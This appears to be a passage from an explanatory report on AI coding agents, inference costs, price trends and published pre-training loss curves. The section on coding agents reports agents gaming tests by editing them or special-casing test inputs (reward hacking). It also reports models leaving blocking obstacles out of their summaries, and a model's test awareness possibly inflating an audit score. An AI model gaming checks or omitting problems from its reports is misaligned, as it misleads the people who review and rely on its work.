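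The two trials differed in important ways. Peng's volunteers wrote a standard program from scratch in an unfamiliar setting. METR's developers knew their projects well, and much of what they knew was not written down where the model could read it. Kwa and colleagues had found that, on METR's own code, contractors without such knowledge took 5 to 18 times as long to fix an issue as the maintainers did, and that AI agents succeeded about as often as the contractors' times predicted. A job that took a maintainer 20 minutes was therefore more like a job of at least an hour and 40 minutes for the model, whose horizon was about an hour. The model would fail more often than not, and when it did, the developer would lose the time spent writing instructions, waiting and checking.

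Horizons have grown so much since then that neither result describes today's tools, but newer results have been hard to get. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but concluded that its data were unreliable, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected to gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make it look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. And it is hard to tell how much time each task took when a developer has several agents working at once.

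METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes getting around the refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In a pilot, participants had eight hours of working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the other group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot tested only one task, of a kind that suits AI well, in which a measurement immediately shows whether a change helped. It also compared one model with another, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

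Faster coding may not mean that a company produces more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events, including code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. They measured how firms changed after adopting AI and compared them with firms that adopted it at other times. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because firms choose when to adopt, but it covers ordinary work on a large scale. Coding assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but output rose by less. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes had to be revised.

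### Coding agents in 2026

Most of the leading companies now sell agents that work this way. Anthropic's is called Claude Code. OpenAI's is called Codex, though it has little in common with the 2021 model of the same name. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent works through the project's files and returns a set of changes to review.

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Today AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much it speeds up the work, since writing code is only part of an engineer's job and people may ask AI for code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. A November 2026 METR study, cited by Newsroom America, addressed speed more directly and found that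 AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The published version is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

The tests that make coding agents effective also lead to their best-known fault. An agent whose goal is to make the tests pass can fix the program, but it can also change the tests or write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Researchers call this reward hacking, because reinforcement learning gives the same reward either way. Reward hacking also affects measurement, so METR removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to cheat on. It uses software to flag suspicious runs, which several people review before it publishes a time horizon.

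Agents can also leave problems out of their reports. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI said that in two of its tests, the new models omitted obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex made these omissions much less common. Such an omission can do more harm than an ordinary bug, because running the program may reveal a bug, but a reviewer who relies on the agent's summary has no reason to look for a skipped step.

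## What does it take to serve these models to a billion users?

A model is trained once, but every reply takes new computation. Chatterji and colleagues counted 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week from 700 million users in mid-2025, or about 26 per user. At that rate, a billion users would send 3.7 billion messages a day. As an illustration, suppose a model with 70 billion parameters answers all of them, reading 2,000 tokens and writing 500 each time. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, that takes 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, about four times as much as GPT-3's whole training. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The service would need about 150,000 of these chips if they averaged 10 percent of their peak speed, or 1.5 million if they averaged 1 percent. That percentage depends mainly on how well the software uses the chips' memory.

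### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides the work of answering a request into two phases. In the prompt phase, the model processes the user's whole text in one pass and produces the first token of its answer. In the generation phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it.

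Attention at each new position uses the keys and values of all earlier positions. These never change, because the mask stops later tokens from affecting them, so the software keeps them in memory in a key-value cache. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, a model with a cache processes 1,499 tokens in all. Without one, it would reprocess the whole sequence for each new token, for a total of about 625,000 tokens.

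The cache takes a lot of memory. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, each of the 80 layers stores 8 heads, and each head holds a key and a value of 128 numbers for every token. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one token takes

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is about 0.33 megabytes, so a 100,000-token context takes about 33 gigabytes. The parameters take 140 gigabytes. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, which leaves 500 for caches:

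| Length of each conversation | Cache for each | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.33 GB | about 1,500 |
| 10,000 tokens | 3.3 GB | about 150 |
| 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | 15 |
| 1 million tokens | 328 GB | 1 |

Memory also limits speed. To generate one token, the chips must read all 140 gigabytes of parameters. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so eight of them need about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for that token takes only about 0.02 milliseconds, so the chips spend the rest of the time waiting for data. In the prompt phase, thousands of tokens share a single read, so the chips stay busy. This is one reason output tokens cost more than input tokens. For GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

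### Serving many people at once

The biggest saving comes from batching, in which the server generates the next token for many users together, using one read of the parameters for all of them. On the chips above, a batch would need about 300 users before the arithmetic took as long as the reading. Early systems made everyone in a batch wait for the longest answer, but newer systems let finished requests leave and waiting requests join after every token.

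A large batch slows each user's answer somewhat, and the server has to hold everyone's cache in memory. It also has to read each user's cache separately for every token, so batching doesn't reduce that work. Four users with 100,000-token contexts need 131 gigabytes of cache, almost as much memory as the parameters. Long contexts are therefore more expensive to serve than the extra arithmetic alone would make them.

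Kwon and colleagues found that earlier serving software wasted most of the cache memory. For each request, it reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for the longest answer the request might need, and only 20 to 38 percent of the space held real tokens. Their program, vLLM, splits the cache into small blocks and assigns them as the answer grows, much as an operating system manages a computer's memory. It served 2 to 4 times as many requests at the same speed per user, with no change in the answers. *GraniKV* (2026) describes this method as standard today.

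Many requests also begin with the same text, such as a company's instructions to its chatbot. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, explains how SGLang keeps old caches, finds the one that matches the longest opening stretch of a new prompt, and computes only the rest. The server uses some memory to store caches that it may never reuse. OpenAI charges 90 percent less for input tokens that it reads from a cache.

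### Storing less

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 64 attention heads in each layer, but they share 8 sets of keys and values. With a separate set for each head, the 100,000-token cache would take 262 gigabytes. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) measured how this sharing affects quality. They averaged the key and value heads within each group of a trained T5 model, then trained the model for another 5 percent of the original steps.

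| Stored sets of keys and values | Time per answer | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| One for each head | 1.51 seconds | 47.2 |
| 8 | 0.28 seconds | 47.1 |
| 1 | 0.24 seconds | 46.6 |

Eight sets of keys and values gave most of the speedup with almost no loss in quality. Five of the seven tests were summarization tasks scored by word overlap, which Ainslie and colleagues call a flawed measure, so the true loss could be larger.

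Developers can also store numbers with fewer bits, which is called quantization. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory for the parameters and the time needed to read them. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) reports text generation 1.8 times as fast in 8 bits. The lower precision alone gave a 1.4-fold speed-up, and the rest came from a software feature that the freed memory made possible. Developers can quantize the cache too. In *RTP-LLM* (2026), Alibaba's engineers tested a model with 32 billion parameters, and adding an 8-bit cache to 8-bit parameters cut the time for a batch by 35 to 40 percent. Perplexity stayed within 0.01 of the 16-bit version.

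Average scores can hide rare failures. Meta found that 8-bit arithmetic sped up Llama 3's prompt phase by up to 50 percent. But until Meta capped certain extreme values, the model occasionally wrote corrupted answers, even though its benchmark scores looked normal.

### Drafting with a small model

Another method, speculative decoding, uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle while chips wait for memory. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, say four. The large model then checks all four in one pass, as if they were part of a prompt, and keeps those that come before the first one it rejects. The same pass also produces one new token from the large model.

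The checking rule gives the output exactly the same probabilities as the large model alone. Suppose the small model gives "cat" a probability of 60 percent and "dog" 40, while the large model gives them 30 and 70. If the draft is "dog", the software keeps it. If the draft is "cat", the software keeps it half the time (30/60) and otherwise writes "dog". "Cat" then appears 60 × ½ = 30 percent of the time, which matches the large model.

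If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability a, and there are k tokens in a draft, one pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

tokens. For a draft of four, that is 3.4 tokens when a is 0.8 and 1.9 when a is 0.5. The method therefore works best on predictable text. In 2023, Charlie Chen and colleagues at DeepMind paired Chinchilla with a draft model of 4 billion parameters and generated text 2 to 2.5 times as fast. The cost is memory for the second model and arithmetic spent on rejected tokens. On a server with a large batch, the chips have little arithmetic to spare, so the gain shrinks.

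### Smaller models and model families

Unlike the methods above, which speed up a model and leave its answers almost unchanged, distillation replaces the model with a cheaper one. A large model answers many prompts, and the developer trains a small model on those answers. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's written solutions, and one with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, well short of R1 but ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

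A small distilled model can be less capable than its benchmark scores suggest. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Below some size, a model probably can't have strong general abilities as an agent, no matter which model it is distilled from.

No single model suits every request, so companies sell families of models and often offer each one at several levels of reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis reported in fall 2026 that the average task in its Intelligence Index, a set of tests that includes office work and coding, cost $0.51 with Claude Sonnet 5 at its lowest effort and $0.82 with GPT-6 Astra. At maximum effort, Sonnet 5 scored 38 and Astra 53. On an earlier version of the index in June, Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56, but Fable 5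 cost nearly twice as much per task, $3.25 compared with $1.78 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

A developer can save money by routing, which means sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Suppose a small model costs 10 cents a task and a large one costs a dollar. If the small model tries every task and the large one redoes the 30 percent that fail, the average is 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40 cents. This requires a way to detect failures, such as running a program's tests. Without one, a router has to choose a model from the request alone, and a wrong choice can make the answer worse. OpenAI put a router into ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. Sam Altman said the model had seemed "way dumber" while the router was broken for part of a day.

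### How fast prices have fallen

In late 2021, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens and scored 43.9 percent on MMLU. By October 2024, a small Google model that scored 75 percent cost 7 cents per million. These figures come from a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI, which fitted a trend to the price of the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of six tests. The price per token fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI doubted that they would last. It left out reasoning models because they use many more tokens, so comparing prices per token would understate the cost of using them.

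Epoch AI's newer study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), solves this problem by measuring the cost of a whole answer. It estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on the science test GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. The cost of reaching a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors reach it too.

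Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that prices fell more slowly, by 5- to 10-fold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that better methods cut prices 3-fold a year, more than cheaper hardware or shrinking profit margins did.

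All these studies measure prices and test scores. Prices can fall below cost while investors cover a company's losses. A firm that uses a model for real work also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the results, and those costs probably fall more slowly.

Buyers also rarely stay at a fixed level of performance. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) tracked token prices by class of model. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest class and every 1.55 years in the middle class. Someone who always buys the current budget model therefore sees prices fall about 1.9-fold a year and gets the rest of the gain as better answers.

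### Why bills can still rise

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending per question. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

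The estimate at the start of this section assumed 500 tokens per reply. If longer reasoning raised that to 15,000, the same billion users would need about a million chips instead of 150,000.

Agents add to this because each step sends the model the whole context again. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the context ends at 100,000 tokens, but the model has received 2.55 million tokens of input in total. At GPT-6 Astra's price, the input would cost $25.50 without caching. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price and a 25 percent surcharge for storing new ones, it costs $3.70. By comparison, a single question of 2,000 tokens costs 2 cents.

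Newer models need fewer tokens to reach a given result. To solve about 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December, at about a third of the total cost. Epoch AI made this comparison in its newsletter, in reply to Toby Ord's worry that long reasoning will stay expensive. But people give the newer models harder and longer tasks.

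Price per token has become a poor guide to the cost of a task. GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but in September it matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index at about 40 percent of the cost per task. It also matched Fable on Artificial Analysis' coding index at about 60 percent of the cost, because it used fewer tokens than any other agent tested.

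### Memory chips and power

Kwon and colleagues expected memory to become the bottleneck, noting in 2023 that Nvidia's H100 chip was more than twice as fast as the A100 but still had 80 gigabytes of memory. AI companies now buy so much memory, especially the fast kind that sits next to the processor, that other industries face shortages, as Howell (2026) describes in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, was 369 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4 percent (TechRadar, *Memory price skyrockets*). These estimates imply that the average price rose about 4.5-fold.

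New memory supply will take time. Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects the worst of the shortage to last through mid-2027 and doesn't expect supply and demand to balance before late 2028. His company benefits if the forecast makes customers hurry to buy.

Electricity is the other limit. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the million chips in the example above would need 0.7 gigawatts, most of the output of a large nuclear reactor, before counting cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Because running costs are relatively small, the price of power matters less than getting it, and power plants and grid connections take years to build.

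Demand is growing faster than the supply of chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute, for training and use together, grows 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, and that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The number of people and agents that the available chips can serve depends heavily on the models used. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports Epoch AI's upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future, which assumes that they all run on cheap models.

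## Did pre-training stop paying off?

OpenAI's base models became only slightly better at predicting text between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, in December 2025. Over those years, many people in the field concluded that bigger pre-training runs were no longer worth their cost. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' losses going back several years. The figures confirm that pre-training gains slowed and show that the loss has since started to fall again, much faster at OpenAI than before. The cause is harder to determine from these figures because neither company disclosed how much compute it used for each model.

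### How much the runs grew

OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3 but not of GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 starts from unconfirmed reports that OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion low-precision operations per second. If the chips averaged a third of that for 95 days, the total is

25,000 × 95 × 86,400 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.33 = 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

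Every figure in the table except GPT-3's compute is an estimate. Epoch AI estimated the compute figures and the cost of Grok 4, and the other costs come from Stanford University's AI Index, which worked with Epoch AI. Each cost is for the final training run, calculated as if the developer had rented the chips.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
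| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $4 million |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $78 million |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | $191 million |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million |

GPT-4 took about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3, and Grok 4 took about 24 times as much as GPT-4. Both steps amount to roughly a fourfold increase a year. Stanford's 2025 index found a slightly faster pace across notable models, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). Datasets for language models doubled every eight months, and the electrical power needed for training doubled about every year.

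Costs rose more slowly than compute, because newer chips do more work per dollar. Grok 4 took 1,600 times as much compute to train as GPT-3 but cost only a little over 100 times as much. But the cost of the final run leaves out salaries and failed attempts, and Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

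Grok 4's total includes reinforcement learning, which took about as much compute as pre-training if xAI's chart is right. In that case, pre-training took about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 12 times GPT-4's total.

### The case for a slowdown

The doubts became public in November 2024, when several news outlets reported that the leading companies were disappointed with their newest models. Foundation Capital's *Has AI scaling hit a limit?* summarizes the reports. OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, had improved far less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3, and was not consistently better at coding. Google's new Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, and Anthropic had delayed its next Claude. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that "we're back in the age of wonder and discovery".

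A month later, at the NeurIPS conference, Sutskever said that pre-training as we know it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and compared its text to a fossil fuel. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research head, predicted that reasoning would define 2025 while pre-training would bring diminishing returns.

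OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model so far. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had tried it early, put its pre-training compute at about ten times GPT-4's. He found everything a little better, in ways that were hard to point to. He then posted GPT-4's and GPT-4.5's answers to five prompts, and his readers preferred GPT-4's on four of them.

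OpenAI's own tests were kinder to GPT-4.5, but they also included a small reasoning model, o3-mini:

| Test (% correct) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |

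GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, by a wide margin on facts and science. But o3-mini did better than GPT-4.5 on three of them and was far cheaper. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and OpenAI removed it from its API in July 2025.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was probably the first model in OpenAI's main series to use less than its predecessor. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI did this because it could get more for its money by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model, and lacked the time and experience to do the same at GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs.

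Sara Hooker, who had led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the broadest version of the argument in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, an essay from late 2025. She argued that the relation between training compute and performance had become uncertain and was changing fast. One of her examples is that Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, an open model with more than 20 times as many parameters, within about a year of Falcon's release. This is good evidence that size alone is a poor guide to quality, but weaker evidence against scaling, because Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about four times as much text as Falcon 180B was trained on, and developers can apply the same improved methods to larger models.

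### The losses OpenAI published

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models on the fixed set of its own code. The next table combines some of these losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which differs from Epoch AI's own by a few points. Most of the figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. The middle column converts each loss into e^(−loss), the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token.

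| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | |

The loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for a lower loss in GPT-4.5. It began to fall with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), so most of the fall came after GPT-5.5. At that model's release, Pachocki told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow" and predicted extremely significant improvements in the medium term, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been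 "surprisingly slow"*.

Cotra and Denain, researchers at METR, fitted two straight lines to the released models, leaving out the unreleased one. They estimated that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, going from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would have taken more than six years. The ratio is uncertain because each line is fitted to only a few of the 12 points, and 机器之心 gives a range of roughly 4 to 10 times.

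OpenAI also linked levels of loss to what models could do at the time, and found that as the loss fell, models could do more tasks without writing out a chain of thought. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, says lower losses have come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could follow as early as 2027, with AI contributing.

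These links describe the past better than they predict the future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said in response to the chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The abilities also depend on post-training, which changed a lot over the same years.

### Could the chart be misleading?

OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens (a made-up figure), the same total uncertainty would be spread over fewer tokens, so the loss per token would go up. GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96 in the new units, and GPT-4o would have cut the loss by nearly 6 percent instead of less than 1. The switch could therefore have hidden some progress in 2024. It can't explain the fall in loss in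 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, this time to one with smaller tokens.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Chance matters less than in an opinion poll, because every model was tested on the same code and any oddity in it affects them all. The greater risk is that the code suits some models better than others. If part of the test set came from OpenAI's own models, newer models trained on similar code would predict it more easily. More code in the training text would also lower the loss without making a model better at anything else. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts it but considers it possible.

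The chart also plots loss against dates instead of compute. The scaling laws predict how much the loss falls as compute rises. A curve over time can't test that prediction, because it doesn't show how much of the drop came from bigger runs and how much from better text and methods. Raschka takes the chart as evidence that pre-training never reached a plateau, but he would still like to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

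### Anthropic's curve

The best check on OpenAI's figures comes from Anthropic, which published its own losses on December 4 in a post by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a lead author of the 2020 study of scaling laws. Each company tests on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves can be compared.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
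| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | fall 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

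Anthropic's loss also stayed flat for a while and then fell, on different text and with a different tokenizer, so OpenAI's whole pattern is unlikely to be an artifact. Anthropic's speed-up is much smaller, though. 机器之心 describes the curve as dropping sharply in 2026, but its own numbers show a milder drop. The loss fell by 0.027 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at about the same rate between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos Preview. Counting the unreleased model, it has fallen by about 0.043 a year since April, which is faster but far from seven times as fast. Anthropic's flat stretch was also shorter, with three versions of Claude Sonnet at the same loss over eight months. OpenAI's base models had stood still for longer, so the sevenfold figure may reflect OpenAI's situation more than pre-training in general.

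### What loss leaves out

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures partly to support a proposal for slowing AI development. Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also wants agreed measures but gives three reasons why loss is a poor basis for a limit.

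His main objection is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their capability scores range from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than all three but scored 137. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum abilities, not its maximum.

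He also thinks developers could easily distort the measure. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of a run, add a second training objective or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. Any of these could raise the measured loss without making the finished model worse. A higher loss wouldn't hurt sales, because customers don't choose a product by its loss. To look worse on a capability test, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, adds that differences in tokenizers and test text make it hard even to define a common limit.

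The last objection is about safety. If a limit held back pre-training, developers would probably use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal. Anthropic ran an automated audit for misaligned behavior on four models with the same post-training. The scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so models with larger bases scored better. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was the model most aware that it was being tested, which may have improved its score. Stronger base models also carry a risk, because a model that can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning is harder to monitor.

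Loss and capability scores have also moved at different times. The capability index sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat. In 2026 the loss sped up, but the index has not shown a matching change in trend. Stewart reports only that Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 on Epoch AI's version was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. On December 5, METR's researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so two models can gain different amounts from longer reasoning, whatever their base models' losses. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes the note. METR calls the explanation a hypothesis and says it has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

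### Why progress paused and why it resumed

A flat loss can mean that more compute did not lower the loss, or that developers did not spend more compute on a new base model. The second explanation fits much of 2024 and 2025 better. The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 lie within 0.002 of one another, and those of the three Claude Sonnets are equal to three decimal places, so each group probably shares one base model or several very similar ones. OpenAI and Anthropic were getting large gains from reinforcement learning and had little reason to replace a base model that was cheap to run.

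They also had trouble running anything bigger. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points out that the servers in common use held 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of fast memory across eight linked chips, while Nvidia's newer 72-chip systems hold 14 to 20. At 8 bits per number, the parameters of a two-trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes, which fits easily in one of the new systems but not in one of the older servers. Nesov expected OpenAI to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its main model until it had enough of the new systems, in mid to late 2026. Another forum post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, likewise predicted that training compute would keep growing until 2026, when the first one-gigawatt data centers for a single AI company would be ready.

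GPT-4.5 is the strongest evidence that returns from pre-training had shrunk. By Karpathy's rule of thumb, the steps from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 each increased pre-training compute tenfold. The first step cut prediction loss by about 8 percent and the second by about 4, while the 2020 compute law predicts 11 percent for each. The change of tokenizer may explain some of the shortfall, and the law came from much smaller models trained on web pages. The extra compute still made GPT-4.5 better at predicting text than any earlier OpenAI model, but for most uses OpenAI got more from spending the same money on reasoning.

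Anthropic's recent progress has not come mainly from larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and another lead author of the 2020 study, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them far less. Some of these were the most capable models in the world when they came out. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Kaplan credits better algorithms and thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, although it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This matters for regulation because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ FLOP as their threshold for a frontier model. OpenAI has not said how much compute went into GPT-6.2 Astra, so its faster fall could owe more to scale.

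One rough estimate of how much base models contribute today comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models with similar base-model losses, he found that capability scores still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. Roughly half of the progress therefore came with better pre-training and half from everything else. He is unsure whether this split holds for the leading closed models. Distillation could distort it, because it can make an open model more capable without a better base.

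The evidence supports a narrower claim than Sutskever's. Around 2024, a larger pre-training run became a worse use of money than reinforcement learning, and developers mostly stopped paying for one. Better-trained base models have since brought large gains again, and Anthropic achieved them without record amounts of compute. Only the companies can know how much a tenfold larger run would add to today's best methods, because only they have both the training losses and the compute.
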